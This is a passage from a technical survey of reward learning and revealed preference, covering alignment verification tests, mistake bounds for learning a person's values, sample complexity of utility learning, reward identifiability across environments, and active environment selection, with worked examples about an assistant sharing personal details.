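If the agent maximises a weighted sum of features that the tester also knows, each question about its preferences rules out some of the possible weights. In one example, an agent has to cross an island to reach a goal. The tester gives the goal a score of 50, each land cell −1 and each water cell −50. The tester can verify any such agent with two questions: whether it would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and whether it would rather cross land than water.

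Brown and colleagues also tried the method in a driving simulator, where a program first had to infer the tester's values from their preferences between pairs of trajectories. With simulated testers, one test was perfectly accurate using six of the 100 questions asked. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

A tester who can design the environments needs only two to verify an agent for every environment with the same states and reward. The tester first rescales their reward so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. In every other state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. If a state scores 0.6 and the tester allows an error of 0.05, the gamble has a 55% chance of success in one environment, where the agent should stay, and a 65% chance in the other,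 where it should gamble. An agent that does both must give the state a score between 0.55 and 0.65.

Because a policy specifies an action in every state, the two environments test all the states at once. If the agent passes, its rescaled reward is close to the tester's everywhere, and the bound described earlier guarantees low regret in other environments.

The test is short only because Brown and colleagues assume that the agent maximises some fixed reward and that the tester can see its whole policy. If the tester can only watch an agent's actions and knows nothing else about it, no finite number of observations can verify exact alignment, because an agent that acts at random might happen to choose correctly every time.

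### Why a long run without surprises proves little

In everyday use, an assistant usually learns about its mistakes when someone objects. Amin and colleagues study a learner that proposes a policy for each new task. If the policy's regret exceeds ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates what they would have done.

They prove that if no possible task could surprise the person again, however the learner breaks ties, then every component of the learner's estimate is within ε of the true value. Suppose one component is off by more than ε. There is a task whose goal exactly cancels the learner's estimate, which makes the learner indifferent between all actions. Let one action produce nothing and another produce one unit of the misjudged component. The true values of these actions differ by more than ε, so the learner might pick the worse one and surprise the person.

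For example, suppose a detail is worth 12 minutes to the person, the learner estimates 15, and the person tolerates a regret of up to 2 minutes. If a service offers 15 minutes for the detail, the learner is indifferent. If the learner refuses, the person loses 3 minutes, which is more than they tolerate, and is surprised.

The result requires that no possible task could cause a surprise, which is a much stronger condition than no recent task having caused one. Amin and colleagues note that a learner gets little new information when tasks keep resembling earlier ones, and that a learner that doesn't choose its tasks cannot make the remaining surprises happen.

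Suppose that the learner's estimate is 50 minutes, the true value is still 12, and every service offers less than 10. The learner will correctly refuse every time. After a thousand tasks without a surprise, its estimate is still wrong by 38 minutes. If a service then offers 49 minutes for a detail, the learner will refuse, and the person will be 37 minutes worse off than if it had accepted. The learner could have predicted this risk from its fitting set, which still contains every value from 10 minutes upwards.

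## How many tasks are needed

The number of tasks a learner needs depends on who chooses them, because it can watch a thousand similar tasks and learn almost nothing. Amin and colleagues study two extremes: the learner designs every task itself, or tasks arrive in any order, including the worst order for the learner. Both results use the additive model, where the person's reward is θ + R and the learner knows the task goal R.

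### When the learner designs the tasks

Suppose θ gives each state a number between −1 and 1. Adding the same constant to every number changes no choice, so the learner can fix one reference state at 0.

In Amin and colleagues' algorithm, the person can either stay in a state forever or move to the reference state, where the reward is always 0. Staying in state s earns θ(s) + R(s) in every period, so a person who stays reveals that θ(s) is at least −R(s), and a person who leaves reveals that it is at most −R(s). The learner chooses R(s) so that −R(s) is the midpoint of the range still possible for θ(s), and either choice by the person halves that range.

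One demonstration does this for every state at once, so the searches run in parallel. The person is equally likely to start in any state, which means the demonstration shows what they do in each, and the learner can set R separately for each state.

Three kinds of detail show how this works. Suppose the learner knows that each is worth between 0 and 32 minutes to the person, and the true values are 13 minutes for an address, 7 for a phone number and 21 for a date of birth. Each task makes a separate offer for each detail:

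| Task | Address | Phone number | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 minutes: shares | 16 minutes: shares | 16 minutes: refuses |
| 2 | 8 minutes: refuses | 8 minutes: shares | 24 minutes: shares |
| 3 | 12 minutes: refuses | 4 minutes: refuses | 20 minutes: refuses |
| 4 | 14 minutes: shares | 6 minutes: refuses | 22 minutes: shares |
| Range left | 12 to 14 | 6 to 8 | 20 to 22 |

On the scale from −1 to 1, each range is 2/2ᵏ wide after k demonstrations, so its midpoint is within 1/2ᵏ of the truth. The learner needs about log₂(1/ε) demonstrations to get every component of θ within ε. Four are enough for ε = 0.1, since 1/16 is about 0.06, and seven are enough for ε = 0.01. If every component is within ε, the learner's regret is at most 2ε in any task, so five demonstrations bring the regret below 0.1.

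The number of demonstrations doesn't depend on the number of states, but the person's work grows with it. Four demonstrations contain 40 yes-or-no answers when there are ten states besides the reference state, and 400 when there are a hundred.

### When tasks arrive in any order

An assistant usually can't choose which tasks it gets. The previous section ended with a setting in which a regret above ε surprises the person and prompts a demonstration. Amin and colleagues call each such surprise a mistake and bound the number of mistakes.

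Each option is described by a list x of d amounts, scaled so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. The person's θ is a list of d weights on these amounts. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features, however many states the tasks have.

The learner keeps track of an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every θ still possible, and acts as if its centre c were the true θ. Suppose it picks option x, and the surprised person shows that x* was the best one. The learner then knows two things:

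(θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε, because its regret was more than ε

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because x scored at least as high as x* under c

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the task goal:

(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε

The true θ therefore lies on one side of a flat cut through the centre, and the learner can discard everything on the other side. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and uses the new centre from then on.

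The number of mistakes is limited because each one shrinks the ellipsoid, which can only become so small:

1. The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius √d, which is just big enough to contain every list of weights between −1 and 1.
2. Each mistake multiplies its volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The volume doesn't halve, because the new ellipsoid bulges out beyond the half it has to enclose. For d = 10, the guaranteed reduction is only 4.4%.
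3. Any discarded candidate differs from the true θ by more than ε/2 in at least one weight. If it didn't, it would have scored x* above x by enough to survive the cut. A ball of radius ε/4 therefore always remains. The radius is ε/4 instead of ε/2 because the true θ may be in a corner of the starting range.

The starting volume is (4√d/ε)ᵈ times the volume of the ball that always remains. Taking logarithms and dividing by the reduction per mistake gives the bound:

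number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε)

With ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065 for d = 10 and about 121,000 for d = 100. One factor of d arises because the learner has to remove more volume as the number of dimensions grows, and the other because each cut removes a smaller share of it.

### Mistakes that no learner can avoid

A better algorithm might make fewer mistakes, but Amin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid them all. In their proof, an opponent picks each of the d weights at random, then asks about one weight at a time by offering a choice between an option worth nothing and one unit of the matching feature. The opponent sets the task goal so that the point of indifference is in the middle of the range still possible for that weight. The learner can only guess, and is wrong about half the time. After a question about each of the d weights, every range is about half as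 wide, and the opponent starts again.

This continues until the ranges are so narrow that a wrong guess causes a loss of less than ε. The expected number of mistakes is at least (d/4)·⌊log₂(2/(5ε))⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

| Weights (d) | ε | Designed tasks needed | Mistakes no learner can avoid | Ellipsoid learner's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 1,065 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 7 | 12.5 | 1,571 |
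| 100 | 0.1 | 4 | 50 | 121,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 7 | 125 | 168,000 |

In the third column, ε is the error allowed in each weight, and in the last two it is the regret the person tolerates. Greater precision requires few extra tasks in every column, because the number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Adding weights requires many more tasks unless the learner designs them.

The third and fourth columns both require a number of yes-or-no answers proportional to d·log(1/ε). They look further apart because each of the opponent's questions concerns one weight, while a designed task covers all of them. The last column is larger by roughly another factor of d, and these results don't show how much of that difference a better algorithm could remove.

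### What a limit on mistakes leaves out

The bound limits the number of surprises but not the number of tasks over which they occur. It doesn't show when they will happen, so an assistant's owner can't use it to tell whether the next task is safe. It also counts a regret just above ε the same as a very large one.

It also depends on the person noticing. Amin and colleagues say a suboptimal policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't realise it is suboptimal. That seems reasonable for a slightly slow route to work, but less convincing for an assistant that gives away an address, since the person may not find out for years.

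The bound also assumes that each demonstration reveals a whole policy, or at least how much time the person would spend in each state on average. In practice, the learner may see only a single attempt, which partly reflects luck. Amin and colleagues adapt the algorithm to this case. The person watches the learner act and steps in when it takes an action more than ε worse than the best one. They then show what they would do from that point on, because if they started from the beginning, they might never reach the situation that caused the problem.

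A single attempt is noisy, so the learner averages a batch of corrections before making each cut. The limit on mistakes then grows in proportion to d²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 therefore multiplies the limit by at least a hundred, whereas the same change raised the limit for the ellipsoid learner with ten weights by about half.

### Recurring goals that the learner does not know

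*Learning from Rational Behavior* (Jabbari, Rogers et al., 2015) uses a similar ellipsoid method when the learner doesn't know any of the objectives. It assumes that there are n objectives and that each task's total objective is the sum of some of them. The learner knows which ones are in the sum but not what they are. The paper's example is an organisation where different members make the purchasing decisions at different times.

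The number of mistakes is at most a polynomial in n, the number of dimensions, and the number of bits needed to write down the objectives and options. The limit on bits matters because any difference between the predicted and actual choice counts as a mistake.

This applies to the additive model if one objective is the common component, which is part of every task, and the others are the goals of recurring kinds of task, such as shopping or travel. The learner can then predict the person's choices in all these tasks after a limited number of mistakes. It still can't identify which part of the reward is common, for the reason given earlier. When the person takes up a new kind of task, the learner must learn another objective and may make more mistakes.

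### When tasks come at random

The tasks in a person's life are not usually chosen by an opponent to cause mistakes. Suppose instead that they are independent draws from a fixed source, such as the mix of shops, clinics and apps that the person normally deals with. The learner must choose correctly in all but a small share ε of new tasks from that source. Because its sample may be unrepresentative, it is allowed a small probability δ of missing this target. Computer scientists call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

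A limit on mistakes that holds for any order of tasks also gives a guarantee for random tasks. If the ellipsoid learner can make at most 1,065 mistakes, it surprises the person in at most 10% of 10,650 random tasks. If it stops at a random point in that run and keeps its current estimate, its expected chance of surprising the person in a new task from the same source is also at most 10%.

A learner can succeed on random tasks even when there is no limit to the mistakes it could make if the tasks came in the worst order. Jabbari and colleagues show this for a learner that knows a person's objective but not their constraints. In three or more dimensions, an opponent who chooses the tasks can force any number of mistakes by specifying them to enough decimal places. When the tasks are random, a simple learner succeeds by treating every mixture of the person's past choices as allowed and picking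 the best one, much like the mixture method of Lindner and colleagues.

Suppose the limits form a region with flat sides and E edges. Each of the person's choices lies on one of these edges, and the learner makes a mistake only if the newest choice lies outside all mixtures of the earlier ones. After t tasks, at most the two outermost choices on each edge lie outside all mixtures of the others. Any of the t choices is equally likely to be the newest, so the chance of a mistake in task t is at most 2E/t. For example, separate upper and lower limits on three quantities form a box with 12 edges, so the chance of a mistake is at most 10% by the 240th task.

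### Why the class of utility functions matters

Random tasks don't help if the learner allows too many utility functions. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012) credits Beigman and Vohra with first treating revealed preference as a PAC learning problem, in 2006. Beigman and Vohra found that no fixed number of choices is enough, even if the learner assumes that utility is increasing and concave.

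For example, the hotel's budget lines never cross while its prices stay the same, so any choices on them satisfy GARP. Choices from ninety-nine budgets therefore can't rule out any point on the hundredth line as the person's next choice. If the budget can be any size within a range, there is always another line for which this is true.

A finite number of tasks is enough under a Lipschitz condition, which prevents a small change in budget from causing a large change in choice. The choice from a budget of 10 then gives the learner some information about the choice from a budget of 10.1.

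Zadimoghaddam and Roth study a much narrower class, in which utility is a weighted sum of d goods and the person can buy at most one unit of each. The person buys goods starting with the highest value per unit of price, until the money runs out. If they buy more of good i than of good j, then the ratio of their values, vᵢ/vⱼ, is at least the ratio of their prices, pᵢ/pⱼ. The learner keeps an upper and a lower limit on vᵢ/vⱼ for every pair of goods. There are about d² pairs, so it needs roughly d²/ε choices, ignoring logarithmic factors.

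*Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) reduces this to about d/ε and proves that no method can do much better. Its learner finds the weights that separate each chosen bundle from its alternatives by the widest margin. These weights depend on only about d of the observed choices, so the other choices serve to check them. If weights built from a few choices also explain hundreds of others, they will probably explain new ones.

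For ten goods and an error rate of 10%, d/ε is 100, and for a hundred goods it is 1,000. These figures are orders of magnitude, because the results leave out constant factors. The number of goods is divided by ε because useful tasks may be rare. If 90% of tasks repeat a familiar choice and the rest are spread evenly over ten unfamiliar ones, each unfamiliar choice comes up on average once in a hundred tasks.

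Balcan and colleagues also consider other kinds of utility function and compare random tasks with tasks where the learner chooses the prices and the budget. The table leaves out logarithmic factors, and n is the number of binary digits in each unknown number.

| Utility function | Random tasks | Chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of goods | d/ε | nd |
| Each good worth less in up to κ steps | κd/ε, if the lengths of the steps are known | nκd |
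| Constant elasticity of substitution | d/ε, if the degree of substitution is known | A fixed number |
| Goods wanted in fixed proportions | A fixed number | A fixed number |

In the third row, the person can replace one good with another, but less and less easily, to a degree set by a single number. With chosen tasks, the learner identifies the utility function exactly, so the last column has no ε.

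The rows differ widely because a single choice reveals more about some kinds of preferences than others. At the hotel, someone whose utility is m + wk takes only minutes if w is below 2 and only details if w is above 2, so their choice shows just which side of 2 w is on. Someone who wants exactly two minutes for every detail will choose (5, 2.5), which reveals the proportion they want. If a learner knows its subject has preferences of this second kind, it has little left to learn after one task.

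The counts for random tasks in the first three rows don't change if goods come in whole units or if the price per unit depends on the quantity, although finding the right weights may take much more computation. The counts also extend to people who don't always follow the formula. If the best weighted sum predicts a person's choices in 95% of tasks, the learner can get its error rate arbitrarily close to 5%.

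### Smooth choices without a formula

Gauthier and colleagues work out what the Lipschitz condition alone provides. With ℓ goods, prices and income drawn at random, and a Lipschitz constant L, the number of choices needed is at most of the order

(1/ε²) · [ ln²(1/ε) · (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ) ]

Here ε is the average distance between the bundle the learner predicts and the one the person chooses.

The exponent ℓ + 1 comes from a packing argument. The person's choices in two tasks can differ by more than ε only if the tasks are more than ε/L apart. Each task is a point with ℓ + 1 coordinates, one for each price and one for income. The number of points that fit into a bounded region at that spacing grows like (L/ε)^(ℓ+1), which limits how many tasks can have unrelated answers.

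With four goods, halving ε multiplies this number of points by 2⁵ = 32 and the factor 1/ε² by 4, so the leading term grows by a factor of about 128. The squared logarithm increases it somewhat further. If doubling all prices and income together never changes what the person buys, the learner can drop one coordinate, and the factor falls from 128 to 64. For a weighted sum of goods, halving the error rate only roughly doubles the number of choices.

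### How prediction is linked to testing

The same count determines how strong the evidence from a passed test is. Suppose the learner has seen enough choices that, with probability 1 − δ, every smooth rule of choice that fits them is within ε of the person's actual rule. If the actual rule is more than ε away from every utility-maximising rule, then with at least that probability no utility-maximising rule fits the data, and the GARP test rejects. The test therefore has power of at least 1 − δ against all departures larger than ε.

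A learner can use this relation to find the number of tasks required for a given power, the power that a given number of tasks provides, or the smallest departure that those tasks would reliably reveal. Gauthier and colleagues stress that these are mainly existence results. To use them, the learner would have to know the Lipschitz constant and the distribution of prices, and both may be hard to find out.

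They also simulated 500 consumers who each spend fixed shares of their income on four goods, then distorted the consumers' responses to prices in a way that no utility function can explain. For each size of distortion, they looked for the smallest number of choices at which a test rejected at least 90% of the time. Prices varied more than they usually do in real data, which makes departures easier to detect.

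The tests covered utility maximisation in general and three narrower models: weak separability, homotheticity (doubling every quantity never changes how a person ranks bundles), and expected utility with two equally likely states of the world. Detecting small distortions required large samples for utility maximisation and weak separability, but only modest ones for homotheticity and expected utility. Large distortions were easy to detect with any of the tests.

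Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people may pass GARP partly because the test misses small departures, while experiments may often reject expected utility because that test detects even negligible ones. Finding no violation of GARP gives an assistant weaker evidence for its model than it would have if its data had passed a test of a narrower model.

In the simulations, halving the distortion raised the number of choices needed to test utility maximisation by only about 37%, compared with the factor of 128 in the bound. The two figures measure departures differently, and the simulations covered one smooth kind of distortion while the bound covers every possible kind. The bound is therefore a poor forecast of how many tasks a typical person would need, though it indicates how many an unusual person might need.

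### What determines the number

The number of tasks needed depends most on the assumed class of utility functions. With ten goods and ε = 0.1, d/ε is 100 if utility is a weighted sum. If the learner assumes only smooth choices with L = 1, the leading term is 10¹³ before constants and logarithms, which is more choices than anyone makes in a lifetime. An assistant that learns from a realistic number of tasks therefore has to assume a narrower class. This favours describing a person's values with a few features, as long as those features include everything the person cares about.

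The number also depends on who picks the tasks. With ten weights, a learner that can pick tasks that test all the weights together needs four or five demonstrations. A learner that has to wait for tasks to arrive may surprise the person hundreds of times, or go years without an informative one.

An average guarantee is much weaker than one that covers every task. If one request in 200 concerns medical records, an assistant could get all of these wrong and still meet a target error rate of 1%. If the person then falls ill and half their requests become medical, the guarantee no longer applies because the mix of tasks has changed, and the assistant could be wrong half the time. Of the results here, only the one for designed tasks gives a number of tasks after which regret is low in every new task, and it requires the person to answer every question correctly.

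## Which kinds of task carry the most information

When a person picks one option over another, the learner finds out which one scores higher. In the additive model, the difference between the two scores is (θ + R)·(x − x′), where x and x′ list the features of the two options. If both options contain the same amount of a feature, its weight cancels out, so a task gives information only about the weights of features on which its options differ.

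Suppose every plan at an online shop requires the person's date of birth. The person may care a lot about keeping it private, but they would pick the same plan if they didn't care at all. Watching more choices at this shop won't show which is true, and neither will changing the task goal, because the weight on the date of birth cancels out when plans are compared.

### Scoring how much the options differ

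Amin and colleagues quantify this idea for a learner that can set the task goals but must work with a fixed set of options. They put the features of the K options in the columns of a matrix X, with one row for each of the d features, and subtract the average option from every column. The singular values of the resulting matrix measure how widely the options are scattered in d perpendicular directions. The spread of X is the smallest of these values, which measures the scatter in the direction where the options differ least.

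If the spread is above zero, there is a series of task goals, of length proportional to d²·log(d/ε), after which every estimated weight can be within

ε · √((K − 1)/2) / spread(X)

of its true value, provided that the learner breaks ties in the right way. The table applies this to three shops, each with three plans. The numbers in brackets are the share of orders for which a plan keeps the person's address private and the share for which it keeps their phone number private.

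| Plans on offer | Spread | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.58 | 1.7ε |
| (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.55, 0.45) | 0.05 | 20ε |
| (0, 0), (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | None |

At the third shop, the address and the phone number always go together, so the learner can find out how much the person values the two combined, but not how that value divides between them. The second shop offers only a slight choice between them, so the guarantee is about twelve times weaker than at the first shop.

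The limit also grows with the number of options, which can be enormous when each option is a policy. Amin and colleagues point out that the limit also holds for any subset of the options, so the learner can calculate it from a few options that differ a lot.

### What a second environment adds

In a sequential task, the environment determines how the options differ. Even if we know someone's whole policy in one environment, we can determine the reward only up to potential shaping, which leaves one free number for each state. Cao and colleagues showed that a second environment can remove this ambiguity.

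In the online shop example from the first section, the person's address each week is either private or held by the shop. Let the shaping potential be p when the address is private and q when the shop holds it, and let the discount factor be 0.9. The table lists the reward changes that would leave behaviour the same at a shop that keeps addresses for ever and at one that deletes them after a week. The second shop has its own potential, with values p′ and q′.

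| Situation | Shop that keeps addresses | Shop that deletes them |
|---|---|---|
| The person keeps the address private | −0.1p | −0.1p′ |
| The person hands it over | 0.9q − p | 0.9q′ − p′ |
| The shop holds it | −0.1q | 0.9p′ − q′ |

A change goes undetected at both shops only if the two columns agree in every row. The top row gives p′ = p, and the middle row then gives q′ = q. The bottom row becomes −0.1q = 0.9p − q, so q = p. The only undetectable change adds the constant −0.1p in every situation, which never affects a choice. Someone who watched the person at both shops could therefore tell a one-off penalty of 9 minutes from a weekly penalty of 1 minute.

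Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test that works for any two environments. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, let γ₁ and γ₂ be the discount factors, and let I be the identity matrix. For each action, write down the block

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

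and stack the blocks for all the actions on top of each other. If there are |S| states, the resulting matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each free number in each environment. The learner can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that 2|S| − 1 of its columns are independent. The one column short of full rank corresponds to the constant.

The shop example has two states, and the matrix has rank 3, as required. If both shops kept addresses forever, the right half of the matrix would be the same as the left half, and the rank would be only 2.

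This result assumes that the person's choices are partly random but favour better actions, and that the learner knows the probability of every choice. Those probabilities already show how much better one action is than another, so a new task goal in the same environment adds no information. But a change in the discount factor can add enough information to recover the reward. In a simulated grid with 100 cells, Rolland and colleagues recovered it from two experts who differed only in their patience, and also from two equally patient experts whose moves went astray at different rates.

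Some parts of a reward stay hidden no matter how many environments the learner sees. Someone may love sunshine, but if nothing they do affects the weather, their actions will never show it. Rolland and colleagues prove that when a state includes a variable like the weather, which evolves independently of everything else, a learner can't identify the reward from any number of experts.

The gap doesn't matter as long as the person can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for predicting behaviour in a third environment, which holds when watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward further. They tested it on a grid where a random wind pushed the agent. Observing experts in four environments with different winds was enough to plan for any other wind distribution, and observing more experts did not help.

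Describing the reward with a few features can restore identification. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two environments gave a rank of 552, but the condition for identification requires 799. Once the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the same two environments were enough to identify it exactly.

### Environments that barely differ

The rank condition is binary, so it doesn't distinguish environments that barely satisfy it from those that satisfy it easily. The two environments in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's earlier example satisfy it, but the exact opposite of the true reward nearly fits both and has a regret of about 4.81 in a third environment. A learner that knew the expert's choice probabilities exactly would reject the reversed reward, but a learner with a limited number of demonstrations may not.

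The expert has influence in only one of the two. There, one action raises the chance that shared details stay shared from 25% to 25% plus a small amount β, and the rank condition holds for any β above zero. If β is one percentage point, the expert avoids the harmful action 50.2% of the time under the true reward and 49.8% of the time under the reversed reward. The learner would need to see that choice about 50,000 times to tell these percentages apart with reasonable confidence.

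Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much the environments differ. The reward changes that are undetectable in an environment form a subspace, like a line or plane through the origin. In the shop example, a reward consists of three numbers, one for each situation, and each shop has a plane of undetectable changes. The two planes always meet along the line of constant changes, and the angle between them measures how much the shops differ.

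In general, mathematicians compare two subspaces using a series of principal angles. For two environments, the first principal angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant changes. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between what remains:

cos θ₂ = the largest value of v·w

where v and w are directions of length 1, one from each subspace, and both are perpendicular to the constant direction. The rank condition holds exactly when θ₂ is above zero.

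Suppose the learner has found a reward under which the expert's behaviour in both environments is within ε̂ of optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that its regret in any environment with the same states and actions is then at most

ε = ε̂ / [ η · σ · sin²(θ₂/2) ]

where η and σ are constants that depend on how people choose and on which rewards the learner allows. Each environment narrows the reward down to a strip around the truth. If two strips cross at a wide angle, their overlap is small. If they are nearly parallel, it is long and thin, and the learned reward may be far from the true one.

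The next table compares the shop that keeps addresses for ever with shops that have some chance of deleting them each week. The last column treats η and σ as fixed.

| Weekly chance of deletion at the other shop | Second principal angle | Limit on regret, compared with the bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0° | No limit |
| 1% | 0.4° | 3,600 times higher |
| 10% | 4° | 40 times higher |
| 100% | 27° | The same |

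Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a grid where the wind sometimes pushed the agent one cell further. The learner saw one expert in a north wind and one in an east wind. The researchers varied the wind's strength from 1% to 100% and the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and widened the angle. The learned reward was then closer to the true one and worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but rearranged controls.

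The formula is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting regret. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the constants tend to make the limit very large, so ε̂ has to be tiny before the limit guarantees much. For the most common model of random choice, the limit grows exponentially with how far ahead the person plans. The limit describes the worst case, and many pairs may do better.

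They also prove that a reward learned in only one environment carries over to a new one if all the principal angles between the two are small. Small angles therefore help a learner that only has to act in environments much like those it knows, though they hinder one that has to discover the reward.

### Choosing which environment to watch next

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that has a fixed list of environments and a limited number of demonstrations. In each of n rounds, it picks an environment and receives m demonstrations there. The aim is to keep the highest regret across the listed environments low. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the learner is given how random the expert's choices are.

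One measure of the information in an environment is how much the expert's behaviour there would change if the weights changed slightly. Formally, this is the matrix H_P of second derivatives of the best achievable value with respect to the weights. If changing the weights in some direction doesn't change the expert's behaviour at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment can help determine the weights in that direction.

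The learner adds up the matrices for the rounds so far to get H_k, the information it already has. The information gain from environment P is then

g_k(P) = the largest value, over all directions v, of (v·H_P v) / (v·H_k v)

where v is limited to directions that at least one environment on the list can reveal. Suppose the learner has 100 units of information about the weight on addresses and 2 about the weight on phone numbers. Watching a task that adds 1 unit about addresses has a gain of 0.01. A task that adds 1 unit about phone numbers has a gain of 0.5.

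Villin and colleagues prove that, once the estimate is roughly right, the learner's regret in an environment is at most about g_k(P) times a factor that is the same for every environment. The environments where the learner could do worst are therefore also the ones where it has the most to learn.

The learner can't calculate the gain exactly, because the gain depends on the true weights. In a warm-up phase, the learner observes each environment in turn until its estimate is reliable enough to guide the choice. In the active phase, it always picks the environment with the highest estimated gain.

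If the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and m isn't too large, the worst regret on the list falls in proportion to

d⋆ · d_U / (n·m)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions that the environments on the list can reveal between them, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects the noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the limit on regret. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. A learner that kept watching them all in turn would have a weaker guarantee if only one of a hundred was informative, because it would spend 99% of its demonstrations on the others.

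The guarantee has an extra term for environments that aren't on the list. This term covers directions that no environment on the list reveals, and more demonstrations cannot reduce it. It applies, for example, when an assistant that has only seen shops that keep addresses forever encounters a shop that deletes them.

In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave learners a list of ten random environments and 100 demonstrations, then tested them in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst regret, multiplied by 100. The middle column covers lists whose environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, and the last column covers lists where some environments were alike and others unusual.

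| How the learner chose what to watch | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Highest information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then highest information gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

On the evenly varied list, most of the benefit came from seeing more than one environment, and careful selection added little. Selection mattered much more on the uneven list, where the algorithm concentrated on a few representative environments and the most isolated one. In a further test with ten equivalent environments, all the methods did about equally well.

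The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a set of 100 random mazes. Choosing mazes by information gain from the start achieved as much with 20 demonstrations as watching them in turn did with 100. The version with a warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the version that produced the fivefold reduction. Villin and colleagues suspect that the warm-up their theory requires is longer than necessary.

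Surprisingly, the algorithm often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls blocked every goal but left room to move, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the ordinary cells were worth the same.

### Experiments with varied tasks

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, consider a teacher who knows the reward and wants to convey it with as little feedback as possible. They prove that one environment may not be enough, however much feedback the teacher gives. Suppose the options in a second environment differ in a direction in which those in the first never do. Shifting the true weights along the part of that direction that feedback from the first environment doesn't constrain would produce weights that fit all possible feedback from the first environment but, if the shift is large enough, contradict feedback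 from the second.

To see how common this is, they generated 200 two-by-three grids, each with two kinds of cell and a randomly placed end point. For each grid, they worked out which rewards would fit the best behaviour from every cell. Some layouts left only a thin wedge of possible rewards, while others left a large region. The learner had complete information about optimal behaviour in every case, so the difference in ambiguity came from the layout.

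The kind of feedback matters for the same reason. Pressing an emergency stop shows only that the person prefers stopping a course of action to continuing it, so it gives no information about features that don't appear along that path. A demonstration is much more informative because it shows that the person prefers it to every alternative from the same starting point. With only a few pieces of feedback, demonstrations reduced the ambiguity most and emergency stops least.

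Larian and colleagues also propose a method for choosing environments. It lists every constraint on the reward that feedback in the available environments could provide, then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered. They compared this method with picking feedback at random, using two simulated domains. Each domain had 50 environments, ten of which were set aside for testing. With the same amount of feedback, their method had zero or nearly zero regret in the test environments, clearly lower than random selection.

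For demonstrations, the method needed four to six environments on average, and random selection used five to seven. Because this difference is small, the method's advantage must have come mostly from which environments and demonstrations it chose. However, the teacher needs to know the true reward to work out the constraints, so a learner that has to discover the reward may need more environments.

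In *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), a simulated robot learns a new task from a few demonstrations of it and many demonstrations of related tasks. For stacking blocks, the robot succeeded more often when the number of related tasks rose from two to four, but going from four to eight made little difference. For pulling a lever, extra tasks hardly helped.

Liu and Zhang conclude that adding more tasks provides little new information once the tasks are varied enough. Their result fits the theory but has other possible explanations. In the main experiment, the robot already pulled the lever successfully 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Block stacking levelled off at a much lower success rate, so something other than the number of tasks must have limited it. The experiment also varied only the number of tasks and did not measure how much they differed.

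### Choosing budgets

Economists face the same problem with budget sets. Two choices can contradict each other only if the budget lines cross, and the test is most powerful when they cross near the bundles people choose (see the section on testing). An experimenter who can't change the prices may still be able to change the budgets.

Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2003), in *Nonparametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*, work out which budgets are most likely to reveal an inconsistency. Each time prices change, the person gets just enough money to buy the bundle they chose last time. Blundell, Browning and Crawford call this series of budgets the sequential maximum power path.

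In the earlier example, the person chose (4, 3) at the hotel. That bundle costs 11 at the clinic's prices, (2, 1), and the clinic's budget was 10, so nothing they chose there could contradict the hotel choice. The next table shows what happens with larger budgets if the person picks at random from the clinic's budget line.

| Clinic budget | Choices that contradict (4, 3) | Chance that a random choice does |
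|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0% |
| 11 | More than 4 minutes | 27% |
| 12 | More than 4⅔ minutes | 22% |
| 14 | More than 6 minutes | 14% |

The best budget is 11, exactly the cost of the earlier bundle. With a larger budget, the person could also buy many bundles they could not afford at the hotel, and choosing one of those would not contradict their earlier choice.

Economists can't set the budgets of ordinary households. Blundell and colleagues instead study many households that face the same prices but spend different amounts. They estimate expansion paths, which show how the average bundle of goods changes as spending rises. They can then use these paths to work out what households would have bought with the budget they want to test.

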